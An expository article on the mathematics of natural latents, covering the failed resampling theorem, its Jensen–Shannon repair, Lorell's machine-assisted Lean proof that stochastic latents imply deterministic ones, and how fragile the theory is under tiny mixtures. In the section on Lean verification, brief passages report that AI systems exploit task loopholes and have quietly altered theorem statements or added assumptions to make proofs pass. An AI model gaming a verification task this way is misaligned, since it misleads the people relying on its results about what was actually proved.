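*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the August 2025 post that claimed the bounty result, started from the resampling theorem. It stated that if all three stochastic errors are at most ε, there is a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε.

The proof first had to bound the mediation error of Λ* as well as its redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell noticed that redrawing Λ from X2 produces the distribution P[X2] P[X1|X2] P[Λ|X2], in which X1 and Λ play the same role, so keeping Λ and redrawing X1 from X2 gives the same distribution. They could therefore apply the resampling theorem a second time with X1 as the latent, which gave a bound on I(X1;X2|Λ*). Λ* would then satisfy one redundancy condition exactly and the other two conditions to within 9ε.

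By the same symmetry, the theorem's failure affects both conditions. In the alarm example, the mediation error rises from zero to 0.020 bits, the same increase as in the redundancy error.

The second half of the proof turns Λ* into a deterministic latent. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent lowers one of its three errors without raising another. The proof replaces Λ* with a Pareto-optimal latent whose errors are no larger, so the error that was already zero stays zero.

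To find out what such a latent looks like, Wentworth and Lorell minimize a weighted sum of the three errors and set its derivative to zero. For two values of the latent that are both possible for some value of X2, comparing the resulting equations gives one expression that depends only on X1 and another that depends only on X2. The two can balance for every combination of X1 and X2 only if each is constant, so both values of the latent imply exactly the same distribution for X1.

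One can then merge the two values. The merged value gives the same predictions about X1, so the mediation error does not change, and merging cannot increase either redundancy error. After all such mergers, each value of X2 is compatible with only one value of the latent, so H(Λ|X2) is zero. H(Λ|X1,X2) is then also zero, so H(Λ|X1) equals I(Λ;X2|X1), which would be at most 9ε.

The proof shows only that a Pareto-optimal latent exists, so it does not specify how to do the mergers. In the bathroom example, Wentworth expected the result to be roughly a two-valued variable separating temperatures at which the mirror fogs from those at which it does not.

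This second half requires one redundancy error to be zero. When a reader asked whether the authors had discovered the structure by examining optimized latents, Wentworth answered that Pareto-optimal latents often lack it, and that the redrawing step was "load bearing". The mergers require a starting latent with one error at zero and the other two small, and without a valid resampling theorem, such a latent is not guaranteed to exist.

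While checking the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory" at over 80%. The uniqueness theorems still held, because their proofs never redraw a latent from one observable, but their scope narrowed. Wentworth and Lorell had given the August result as their reason for largely abandoning stochastic latents and rewriting their March paper around deterministic ones. Without that result, an agent with a noisy latent had no assurance that there was a deterministic substitute to which the September theorem would apply.

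The conclusion could still be true even though the proof was wrong. In the alarm example, the original Λ is already a deterministic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits, so there was no need to redraw it. After the refutation, Harwood reported numerical tests in which the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the total error of the best stochastic one. In 2026, Lorell used a different method to prove that some finite factor is enough.

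### What survives in KL divergence

One early idea for a repair was to make the errors measure only predictions about the observables, by summing over the latent before calculating the KL divergence. But summing the factorization P[X] P[Λ|X2] over Λ always gives P[X], so every latent would satisfy the redundancy conditions with zero error.

In a second approach, Wentworth and Lorell kept the KL divergence and studied how errors build up when a distribution is forced to fit several diagrams in turn. They wanted a property they called "chainability", which means that the divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most a constant times the sum of the separate diagram errors. Lorell found numerical counterexamples for diagrams in general, but the pair obtained a proof for the two redundancy diagrams after discussing the problem with a language model.

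The chain begins by forcing P to fit X1 → X2 → Λ, which gives S = P[X] P[Λ|X2], the distribution of the redrawn latent. Forcing S to fit X2 → X1 → Λ then gives T = P[X] P[Λ*|X1]. The theorem states that

D(P || T) ≤ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

For the proof, let Q = P[X] P[Λ|X1] be the result of forcing P to fit only the second diagram. T also fits that diagram exactly, so the divergence splits at Q, as in factorization transfer:

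D(P || T) = D(P || Q) + D(Q || T).

The first term on the right is I(Λ;X2|X1). For the second term, averaging P[Λ|X] and P[Λ|X2] over X2 for a fixed X1 gives P[Λ|X1] and P[Λ*|X1]. Averaging cannot increase a KL divergence, so D(Q || T) is at most D(P || S), which is I(Λ;X1|X2). Adding the two bounds proves the theorem with a constant of 1.

The same inequality holds for a redundancy diagram followed by the mediation diagram. The three stochastic conditions differ only in which variable is in the middle of the chain, so relabelling the variables proves this case too. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured it separately, and their numerical test had also suggested a constant of 1.

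The inequality does not repair the resampling theorem, because chainability bounds D(P || T), whereas the redundancy error of Λ* is D(S || T). Each divergence averages a log ratio against T, but the first weights outcomes by P and the second by S. In the alarm example, P never produces Λ = 1 when the light is off, so the very low probability of this outcome under T adds nothing to D(P || T), which is only 0.0086 bits, within the limit of 0.01. Under S, the outcome occurs with probability 0.0025 and its log ratio is large, so D(S || T) is 0.020 bits. A reader of Lorell's next post, in October 2025, suggested the same explanation for the original theorem's failure.

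### The nine returns under Jensen–Shannon divergence

About two weeks after the refutation, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P || M) + ½ D(Q || M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

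Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from P or from Q. The JS divergence is the information that the outcome gives about the coin flip, so it cannot exceed 1 bit. It is symmetric, and its square root is a metric, so the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a path through a third.

Let j1, j2 and jm be the JS errors of Λ for X1 → X2 → Λ, X2 → X1 → Λ and the mediation diagram. If one redraws the latent from X2, the new errors are

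- zero for X1 → X2 → Λ*
- at most (2√j1 + √j2)² for X2 → X1 → Λ*
- at most (2√j1 + √jm)² for mediation.

If all the original errors are at most ε, the last two bounds are both 9ε, the figure that Wentworth and Lorell had claimed for the KL divergence. Lorell also gives a simpler form, in which no new error exceeds five times the sum of the original three.

The redundancy proof follows the same path as before, from P[Λ|X2] through P[Λ|X] and P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ*|X1]. The three legs of this path have lengths of at most √j1, √j2 and √j1. The square root of the JS divergence is a metric, so the triangle inequality applies directly, whatever the size of the errors, and Lorell needs neither the scaling step nor the series that caused the earlier problem. A similar path gives the mediation bound.

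The KL divergence has no such shortcut, as the alarm example shows. When the alarm sounds but the light stays off, the latent is always 0 under P, a fair coin flip under S, and 1 with probability 0.0025 under T. The divergence from P to S is 1 bit, and the divergence from P to T is only 0.004 bits. But the divergence from S to T is 3.3 bits, and it grows without limit as the alarm becomes rarer. The JS divergence between S and T cannot exceed 1 bit even here. Over the whole example, redrawing slightly lowers the redundancy error measured by JS divergence, from 0.0031 to 0.0027 bits, and the ratio of the new error to the old stays near 0.9 however rare the alarm is.

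The drawback of this stability is that a latent with small JS errors can still have large KL errors, because the JS divergence hardly distinguishes a probability of 10^−6 from one of 10^−90. The uniqueness theorems use entropies and mutual informations, so they cannot take Lorell's bounds directly as inputs. The merging argument does not carry over automatically either, because it differentiates errors defined by KL divergence.

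Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout the theory and wanted a firmer reason to choose one. One reader argued that symmetry is a poor reason to choose a divergence. In this reader's view, the KL divergence is asymmetric because it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, and anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another replied that this loss is what matters for natural latents, since an agent that relies on an approximate diagram incurs it.

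Lorell also tested the October bounds on systems of three binary variables, using random sampling and an optimizer to search for violations, and found none. The August searches had seemed just as reassuring about a theorem that was false, so the reason to trust the October bounds is their proof.

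## From noisy to deterministic latents: the constant proved in 2026 and its true size

On 11 August 2026, ten months after Harwood and Gillen reported the flaw in the resampling argument, Lorell proved the argument's conclusion. Whenever a good enough stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too, and the total error grows by at most a constant factor C. Lorell's first value for C was 1771, and contributors have since lowered it to 96, though no known distribution needs a factor of even 2.

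### Why a deterministic substitute is worth having

Wentworth and Lorell already preferred deterministic latents in 2024, when they wrote their paper for the ILIAD proceedings. They explain that they kept the stochastic kind because they worried more about whether their results were general enough "to bind to reality" than about a clean story. The theorem for deterministic latents gives no useful bound for a noisy latent such as a coin's exact bias.

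A conversion theorem removes this choice. An agent can start from a noisy latent, replace it with a deterministic one, and then use the minimality, maximality and uniqueness results proved in *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*.

Conversion also matters for anyone looking for natural latents in data. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out, stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to find, because one can search a dataset for three variables such that any two are nearly independent given the third. Each of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two, and one can calculate its errors without modelling any hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell planned to then compute the deterministic relation that ties the three variables together, which is possible only if that relation exists.

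### The statement

Let Λ be any latent over X1 and X2, and let Γ be a function of the pair X = (X1, X2). Their total errors are

- S(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1), the stochastic total
- T(Γ) = I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2), the deterministic total.

Lorell's theorem states that there is a number C such that, for every distribution of X1 and X2 over finitely many values, some Γ satisfies

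T(Γ) ≤ C · S(Λ) for every latent Λ.

The same C works however many values the observables can take. Γ depends only on the distribution of X, so two agents who make the same predictions can in principle calculate the same Γ without comparing their latents.

The theorem doesn't mention any link between Γ and the latent that an agent started with, but the earlier uniqueness theorems supply one. With Λ as the mediator and Γ as the redund, the 2025 theorem gives

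H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2).

With the roles exchanged, the chain-rule version of the 2023 theorem gives

I(Λ;X|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

The third premise of that theorem holds exactly here, because Γ is a function of X. The right-hand sides contain each of the six errors once, so they add up to T(Γ) + S(Λ), which is at most (C + 1) · S(Λ). The original latent therefore nearly determines its substitute, which drops the noise but keeps nearly all of the original's information about the observables.

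### The bounty and the attempts on it

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, there is a deterministic natural latent whose errors are each at most about ε. Factors of 2 or 3 were acceptable. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and go to zero with ε. A counterexample could earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar results. After their own August proof failed, they added "Nope, nevermind" to the notice that had closed the bounty.

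Lorell's theorem implies a bound of the kind they asked for, but with a much larger factor. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε, which is 288ε when C = 96.

Most of the early proposals tried to remove noise from a given latent. Some commenters suggested dropping its low-order digits, and others suggested grouping values that imply similar distributions for the observables. One commenter tested the idea on two flips of a coin whose bias is either k or 1 − k. When k is near 0, the flips nearly determine the bias, so the latent should stay as it is. When k is near one half, the flips share almost no information, and a constant is better. The best choice should change at about k = 0.08, where the largest error of either choice is 0.40 bits. The commenter couldn't find a single construction that switched at that point.

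Wentworth at first advised against making the new latent a function of the observables, arguing that this would introduce zero probabilities and make the KL divergences infinite. A commenter questioned this, and Wentworth later agreed that his argument was wrong. The Γ in Lorell's theorem is a function of the observables.

### From 1771 to 96

In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen had given up on a proof for the time being, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might manage one "in the next year or two". The proof came seven months later. Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to use language models to find it and to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The result came with no prose version. Lorell described the proof as "not suitable for even impolite human company" and did not try to explain where the constant 1771 came from.

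One commenter had nearly reached the result the same way. The commenter prompted Fable, a model made by Anthropic, for two weeks, and it produced what it described as a similar result with a large constant. The commenter then asked for a Lean version. The model found and fixed flaws dozens of times over the next week, and the commenter gave up without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

The constant fell quickly once a complete proof was public. A commenter used Fable to lower it to 698 and submitted the new proof to Lorell's code repository. A later submission lowered it to 96, and the commenter who announced it was optimistic that the constant would soon reach single digits.

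### What the computer check covers

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read an accepted proof, but still needs to read the statement and every definition in it, because the kernel doesn't check whether they express what the author meant. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a successful check is an important signal, but code written by AI also needs some further tests, partly because Lean has had a soundness bug in the past and AI systems tend to exploit loopholes in a task.

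Lorell's theorem has had an unusually strong test of this kind. Before Lorell's post appeared, another researcher had written the conjecture in Lean by hand. After the post, the researcher proved this version using Lorell's files and a small amount of connecting code. This rules out the possibility that the models had quietly altered the statement or added an assumption to make it easier to prove, which the researcher had seen them do elsewhere.

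The researcher also ran the proof through Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for checking proofs whose authors may not be trustworthy. It works from an exported copy of the proof and can check it with a second kernel, nanoda, as well as Lean's own. A false proof would then pass only if both kernels had bugs that let it through.

Other readers made lighter checks. One read the main statement and its definitions and found them correct. Another used two language models to look for exploits and found none. A commenter who used Claude Opus 5 to examine the proof of 698 reported that it compiled from a clean copy, contained no unproved steps, and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Using the model, the commenter also found that the repository's main theorems, which other projects would import, still stated 1771.

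### How much noise can help

If Γ is a function of X, then X2 resolves all the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X1 is known, so the deterministic total of Γ equals its stochastic total. The true value of C is therefore the largest factor by which adding noise can reduce the stochastic total below that of the best function of X.

Two fair coin flips that disagree 11% of the time show the effect. They share 0.50 bits of information, and each leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the other. When the flips agree, the noisy latent in this example takes their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fresh coin flip. The table compares this latent with two functions of X, with all errors in bits.

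| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0, 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0, 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Noisy latent | 0.070 | 0.103, 0.103 | 0.275 |

No function of these two flips has a total below 0.50 bits, so the noise lowers the total by a factor of 1.82. The noisy latent cannot serve as a deterministic one, because each flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

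This is almost exactly the worst case that Harwood and Gillen found among pairs of fair flips. They varied how often the flips disagree and used a numerical optimizer to find the best latent of each kind. The best noisy latents all had the form used here and differed only in the probability, which is 0.95 in this example. They could therefore solve for that probability in Mathematica, and it is a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. The ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic total peaks at 1.81792. Once the flips disagree more than a quarter of the time, noise stops helping, and the constant latent is as good as any the optimizer found.

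Harwood and Gillen call this almost a proof for fair flips. They showed that no small change improves these latents, but they did not rule out a better latent of a very different form. Biased flips did not give a larger ratio in their tests.

### Searches that miss the worst case

Observables with more values are harder to search. Harwood and Gillen searched over distributions of three-valued observables and, for each distribution, searched for the best latent of each kind. The largest ratios they found clustered around 1.79.

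The inner search often stopped at a local optimum, a latent that no small change improves although a better one exists, and this happened more often as the number of values grew. When the search misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, and a few apparently larger ratios turned out to be errors of this kind. The search can also miss the best stochastic latent, which makes the ratio too low and could hide a true counterexample.

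The figure of 1.79 is evidence that the search was incomplete. A three-valued observable is nearly binary when its third value has a probability close to zero, so the worst ratio for three-valued observables cannot be lower than the 1.818 already found for two flips.

For small tables, a computer could try every deterministic latent, which would remove half of the difficulty. Two functions of X count as the same latent if they divide the possible pairs of values into the same groups. Two three-valued observables have nine possible pairs of values, which can be grouped in only 21,147 ways. With four values each, there are more than ten billion groupings. Noisy latents form a continuous family at any size, so a computer can't try them all.

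In August, Lorell reported a slightly higher number, about 1.838, which had kept turning up during testing, and took it to be roughly the true value of C. A commenter doubted this and soon proved that C is at least 1.948. Either C is close to 2 or all these searches have missed much worse distributions.

| Factor | Obtained by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.79 | Harwood and Gillen | Typical largest ratio in a search over three-valued observables |
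| 1.818 | Harwood and Gillen | Largest ratio found for binary observables |
| 1.838 | Lorell | Numerical estimate of C |
| 1.948 | A commenter | Proved lower bound on C |
| 96 | A contributor to Lorell's repository | Proved upper bound on C |
| 698 | A commenter using Fable | Earlier upper bound |
| 1771 | Lorell | First upper bound |

Making a system larger doesn't necessarily make the ratio worse. Take n independent copies of a pair of observables, and treat all the first observables as one and all the second as another. A noisy latent for a single copy can then be used to construct a noiseless one for the whole collection, by an argument that Claude Shannon used for data compression. Draw a long random list of possible sequences of latent values, fix the list, and let Γ be the position of the first sequence that fits the observed data in the way that the noisy latent would. If the list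 is just long enough, the errors of Γ per copy approach those of the noisy latent as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. Wentworth and Lorell had said that they might accept a proof that spread errors over many systems like this, although they didn't expect to need one. Such a proof would not have covered the single pair of flips, where the ratio is 1.82.

### Constant and copy latents

Before there was a theorem, the best general bound came from constant and copy latents, which exist for every distribution. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 has none, because once X1 is known it cannot depend on anything else, and its only error is H(X1|X2). With a copy of X2 as the third candidate, the best of them has a total error of

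min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

The constant latent does well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy does well when one observable nearly determines the other. In Harwood and Gillen's tests on fair flips, the best deterministic latent had almost exactly this error throughout.

They hoped to turn this observation into a proof by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least 1/n times this minimum, for some fixed n. The error of the constant or one of the copies would then always be within a factor of n of the best stochastic latent's error. They tried two ways to prove this lower bound.

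In one attempt, they assumed that all three stochastic errors were small and looked for a contradiction, but found none. In the other, they treated a noisy latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two latents has a redundancy error no larger than the average of their errors. But a proof must show that mixing cannot make the error much smaller than that average. The reverse inequalities they tried gave a factor that grew without limit in extreme cases, and the approach did not cover the mediation error.

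A comment under their post showed that no lower bound of this form can hold. It uses a longer version of the earlier two-bit example. X1 and X2 are strings of 2k fair bits, where the first k bits are the same in both and all the others are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so its error is zero, but the minimum is k bits, which is more than any multiple of that error.

A constant function discards the shared half, while a copy keeps the private half as well. A general proof must therefore show that, for every joint distribution, some function of X separates the shared part from the private part. Harwood and Gillen had a bound on how bad such a function can be. Any function Γ of X satisfies H(Γ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1), because X1 and X2 together determine Γ. But this bound doesn't show how to find a good function.

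The theorem improves on the constant and the copy only for distributions where some noisy latent is far better than both, as the shared half is for the bitstrings. For two fair flips, the stochastic total in Harwood and Gillen's results is always at least the trivial minimum divided by 1.82, so multiplying it by 96, or even by 2, always gives a worse bound than the constant or the copy.

### An apparent ratio above five

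In 2025 a commenter on the bounty post reported a system in which three obvious deterministic latents all had errors above 5ε. The commenter compared the largest single error of each latent, whereas the ratios below 2 compare total errors, so the two results don't conflict.

The construction uses two biased bits, U and V, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.44, V copies U, and otherwise it is drawn independently from the same distribution. The noisy latent is an independent fair bit, Y. X1 records whether U and Y differ, and X2 records whether V and Y differ. The mediation error is 0.089 bits and the redundancy errors are 0.091 bits each, so ε is 0.091 and 5ε is 0.457.

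| Latent | Largest deterministic error | Total deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| Y itself | 0.469 | 1.027 |
| Constant | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Copy of X1 | 0.472 | 0.472 |

All three entries in the middle column exceed 5ε. But the errors of Y under the stochastic definition total 0.271 bits and those of the copy total 0.472 bits, a ratio of only 1.74. The noisy latent's error is split evenly across the three conditions, while all of the copy's error is in one. Comparing the largest errors instead of the totals therefore makes the copy look worse by a factor of up to three.

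The list of candidates was also too short. The commenter later extended it to seven latents, all of which failed in the same way, and then found that the variable recording whether X1 and X2 are both 1 has a largest error of only about 2.5ε. Its uncertainty is split between the two observers, which keeps the largest error low, although its total error is slightly higher than the copy's.

The commenter searched further and easily found other systems with ratios above 5, even when the candidates included this variable and the one recording whether either observable is 1. If those results are right, the factor of 2 or 3 that the bounty asked for may be unattainable for individual errors. The results don't conflict with a small C, because a factor of 1.948 on the totals would still allow an individual error of 5.8ε.

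### Why the errors have to be added together

One reader of Lorell's post disliked the sum and wanted a theorem that bounded only the redundancy errors. Under this theorem, every noisy latent would have a deterministic counterpart that mediates at least as well and whose redundancy error is at most a constant multiple of the noisy latent's. Another commenter replied with a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, and the first reader agreed that this version was false.

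The example again uses two fair flips, which disagree with probability q. Write h(q) for the uncertainty that one flip leaves about the other. The latent copies X1 with probability λ and is otherwise blank, and the choice between the two is independent of the flips. A blank leaves the dependence between the flips as it was, and a copy removes it, so

- the mediation error is (1 − λ) · I(X1;X2)
- I(Λ;X1|X2) is λ · h(q), because X1 is news to someone who knows X2 only when the latent copies it
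- I(Λ;X2|X1) is zero.

We now want a function Γ of the two flips with a mediation error no larger than this. A constant Γ has a mediation error of I(X1;X2), which is too large for every positive λ, so Γ has to vary.

The four pairs of values form a square table, with X1 giving the row and X2 the column. If Γ differs between the two cells of a row, someone who sees only X1 is uncertain about Γ whenever that row occurs. Each row occurs half the time, so this adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy error. The same is true of columns, for someone who sees only X2. A circuit of the four cells crosses each row and each column once. If Γ changes along the way, it has to change back by the time the circuit returns to its start. Γ therefore differs within at least two of these rows and columns, and the redundancy error is at least h(q).

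A copy of X1 has a redundancy error of exactly that much. The ratio of the deterministic to the stochastic redundancy error is therefore h(q) / (λ · h(q)) = 1/λ. With flips that disagree 11% of the time and λ at 0.01, the redundancy error rises from 0.005 to 0.5 bits, a factor of 100. This factor can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a smaller λ.

Adding the errors removes the problem. The total for the noisy latent is (1 − λ) · I(X1;X2) + λ · h(q), a weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so the constant or the copy always does at least as well. The failure comes from requiring an exact match on mediation. A noisy latent can use a coin flip to reach any compromise between the constant and the copy, but functions of X offer only finitely many combinations of errors, and there may be none that meets the requirement.

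Opus 5 also worked out which weaker demands this example does not rule out. If Γ's mediation error may exceed that of Λ by a fixed amount η, a constant Γ is acceptable once λ is at most η/I(X1;X2), so the ratio in this family never exceeds I(X1;X2)/η. If Γ may have up to K times the mediation error of Λ, for some K above 1, the ratio stays below K/(K − 1), which is 2 when K = 2. One could also weight mediation and redundancy differently in the total, whereas Lorell's theorem covers equal weights. The reader who raised the question was working on a weakened version that might be true but had not written it up.

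### More than two observables

With many observables, one could divide them into two large groups and apply Lorell's theorem to those. The factor C would then be the same for any number of observables. But while the two groups would be nearly independent given the resulting Γ, the observables within each group could still depend on one another.

A commenter working mainly with GPT 5.6 has proved a theorem in Lean that treats all the observables separately. It again bounds a sum of errors, with a factor that depends on the number of observables. Opus 5 had advised against assuming that this extension would hold. The proof of 698 used tools made for exactly two variables, such as the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2.

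The first version of the extension also shows that a computer check does not establish that a theorem is the intended one. Lean correctly verified the proof, but the theorem concerned weak redundancy, where all observables but one give the latent. The commenter had meant to prove it for strong redundancy, where any single observable does. The commenter had examined the definitions and was happy with them, but noticed the mismatch while announcing the result. The commenter then extended the proof to strong redundancy and to every case in between, in which the latent can still be recovered when some fixed number of observables is missing.

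### What a smaller constant would be worth

Lorell's first priority after the proof was to lower C to between 2 and 5. This was partly for practical reasons, since with a constant of 96 the errors must be very small before the theorem is useful for a real system. But Lorell mostly wanted to learn why the theorem is true. If the true factor is 2, a proof that reaches only 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. A proof that came close to 2 would have to follow that structure. One reader promised to spend as long as necessary understanding any proof that reached a small constant.

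Lorell also wanted a simpler proof, ideally one that constructs Γ. Trying every grouping of values works only for tables with a handful of cells, so an agent with a noisy latent currently knows that a substitute exists but has no practical way to find it.

Another reader asked why such a simple statement had no simple proof, and suggested that a theory that would make the argument short might be missing, or that the conjecture might not be a natural one. Lorell didn't know, and hadn't studied the machine-written proof closely. The commenter who extended the theorem to many observables doubted that the problem mattered much compared with other open questions about natural latents, but had enjoyed it as one of the harder math problems in the area.

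## Two models that almost agree: a case where no constant suffices

The uniqueness theorems compare latents over a single distribution. Wentworth and Lorell assume in their 2025 paper that Alice and Bob have already converged on the same predictions about the observables. Real agents would usually agree only approximately, and even a small disagreement can add a million bits to the error bound, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in June 2024 in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

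### A channel that copies or scrambles

Let X1 be the million-bit input of a communication channel and X2 its million-bit output. The example is built from two distributions:

- Under P0, X1 is uniformly random and X2 is an exact copy of it.
- Under Q0, X1 and X2 are uniformly random and independent.

Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken. Each leaves a probability of p = 2^−50 for the other possibility, so their models are

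P = (1 − p) P0 + p Q0 for Alice, and Q = p P0 + (1 − p) Q0 for Bob.

Alice's latent is a copy of X1, so its only error is the uncertainty about X1 that remains given only X2. There is uncertainty only because the channel might be broken, which would leave a million bits unknown. Under Alice's model, it averages about 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits, or 9 × 10^−10 bits.

Bob's latent is a constant, so its only error is the information that X1 and X2 share under Q. They share about a million bits if the channel works, but Bob gives that a probability of 2^−50, so the average is again about 9 × 10^−10 bits.

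Each latent is therefore a deterministic natural latent under its owner's model, with a total error below a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

### Fifty bits of disagreement

Almost all of Alice's probability is on outcomes with X1 = X2. She gives each of these about 2^50 times the probability that Bob does, so D(P || Q) is about 50 bits. Almost all of Bob's probability is on outcomes where the strings differ. He gives each of these about 2^50 times the probability that Alice does, so D(Q || P) is also about 50 bits. It therefore takes about 50 bits of evidence to turn either model into the other.

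For a channel with N bits and any small weight p, each latent has a total error of about pN, and each divergence is about log2(1/p). (The post's general formula puts the divergence at p itself, a slip that its own figure of 50 bits corrects.) Suppose that some constant C bounded the gap between the latents by C times the sum of the errors and divergences. We would then have

N ≤ C · (2pN + 2 log2(1/p)).

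Let p = 1/N². The right side becomes C · (2/N + 4 log2 N), which grows only logarithmically, so for every C, the inequality fails once N is large enough. For a given error ε and divergence D, the gap N can be about ε · 2^D. Any valid bound based on ε and D must therefore allow for exponential growth in D.

The failure does not depend on a large divergence, although fifty bits is arguably a large disagreement and Wentworth and Lorell concede that P and Q are intuitively very different distributions. Suppose both agents expect the channel to be switched off 4,999 times out of 5,000, and both observables read "off" when it is. Their models of a working or broken channel then apply only in the remaining cases. If Bob's latent now records whether the channel is on, every quantity in the example is divided by 5,000. The divergences are 0.01 bits and the errors about 2 × 10^−13 bits, but Alice's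 latent still has 200 bits of entropy given Bob's.

The example needs long strings because two functions of a single one-bit observable can never differ by more than 1 bit. The approximate theory fails for tiny mixtures because a very unlikely event can involve an unlimited amount of information. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) compares this problem to how a little noise destroys an exact natural latent, but an approximate latent survives such noise.

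### Why such small errors can hide so much

Each agent averages the errors over their own model. The million bits of unexplained dependence occur in a case that Bob considers almost impossible, so they hardly affect his average. Alice considers the same case almost certain, so under her model Bob's constant has a mediation error of about a million bits, and the 2025 uniqueness theorem correctly gives a bound of about that size. The theorem holds within each model and fails only when one takes Alice's error from P and Bob's from Q.

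The example grew out of an earlier one in which a 50-bit password protects a million-bit channel. Someone who guesses the password at random can send less than a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it can send a million bits. Learning 50 bits can therefore increase the amount someone can send by far more than 50 bits.

A limit on the ratio between the two models' probabilities does give some protection. Suppose Bob never gives an outcome more than K times the probability that Alice gives it. Under his model, her redundancy errors can then be at most K times as large, because every outcome's contribution to them is non-negative. Applying the 2025 theorem under Q gives

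H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + K(d1 + d2),

where m is the mediation error of Bob's latent Λ under Q, and d1 and d2 are the redundancy errors of Alice's latent Λ′ under P. If the models never differ by more than a factor of two, the redundancy term at most doubles. In the channel example K is about 2^50, which makes the bound about a million bits, almost exactly the true gap.

Wentworth and Lorell suggested that a different measure of closeness might solve the problem, though they were reluctant to give up the KL divergence because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics. One candidate is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. For P and Q this distance is almost 1, the maximum, so they would not count as close.

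A small total variation distance between two models doesn't guarantee that their natural latents nearly determine each other. Suppose Bob is certain that the channel is broken, and Alice gives a probability of 0.001 that it works. The total variation distance between their models is then only 0.001. A constant is an exact natural latent for Bob. Alice can use a latent that gives the copied string if X1 and X2 match and is blank otherwise, with a total error of 0.023 bits. Under her model, this latent has about 1,000 bits of entropy given Bob's constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.001 bits, so it doesn't reflect this gap either, but the KL divergence from Alice's model to Bob's is about 1,000 bits.

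### A latent that suits both models

Several readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the theory should be robust in this way. One pointed out that a paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the whole brain, even though the paper contains few bits. Another expected sudden changes of this kind, like phase transitions, but hoped they would be rare. A further objection was that a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would find a latent for each and keep track of each hypothesis's probability, rather than look for one latent over their weighted average.

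The channel example allows a latent of roughly this kind. Let Γ be the common string if X1 = X2, and blank otherwise. An observer who sees only one string knows that Γ is either that string or blank, and is unsure only about whether the channel works. Given Γ, the two strings share almost no information. The table compares the total deterministic errors in bits.

| Latent | Under Alice's model | Under Bob's model |
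|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | 9 × 10^−10 | 1,000,000 |
| Constant | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| Common string or blank | 9 × 10^−14 | 9 × 10^−14 |

Alice and Bob can both use Γ, even though Alice expects it to contain a million bits and Bob expects it to be blank. The definition of an approximate natural latent does not require this, because their original latents already have tiny errors. But those errors are nearly 10,000 times larger than Γ's. A rule that compared each latent with the best available one would exclude both originals.

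Wentworth and Lorell considered a similar requirement, using a latent that any agent can construct from its own model. The agent redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others, and the redrawn values X′ together form the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls such a latent competitively optimal, meaning that its errors are within some bounds of those of any Pareto-optimal latent. X′ almost always contains two copies of the string in Alice's model and is almost always noise in Bob's, where each redrawn value has a 2^−50 chance of being a copy. The two versions of X′ still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X, but Wentworth and Lorell calculate a difference of only about 100 bits in what a given value of X′ implies about X.

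In July 2024 they added a general bound. With n observables, and X drawn from Alice's model,

E[D(P[X′|X] || Q[X′|X])] ≤ n · D(P || Q).

By the chain rule, D(P || Q) is the divergence between the two models' distributions for all observables but one, plus the average divergence between their predictions of the remaining observable given the others. Neither part is negative, so the second is at most D(P || Q). The redrawn values are independent given X, so their divergences add up to at most n · D(P || Q).

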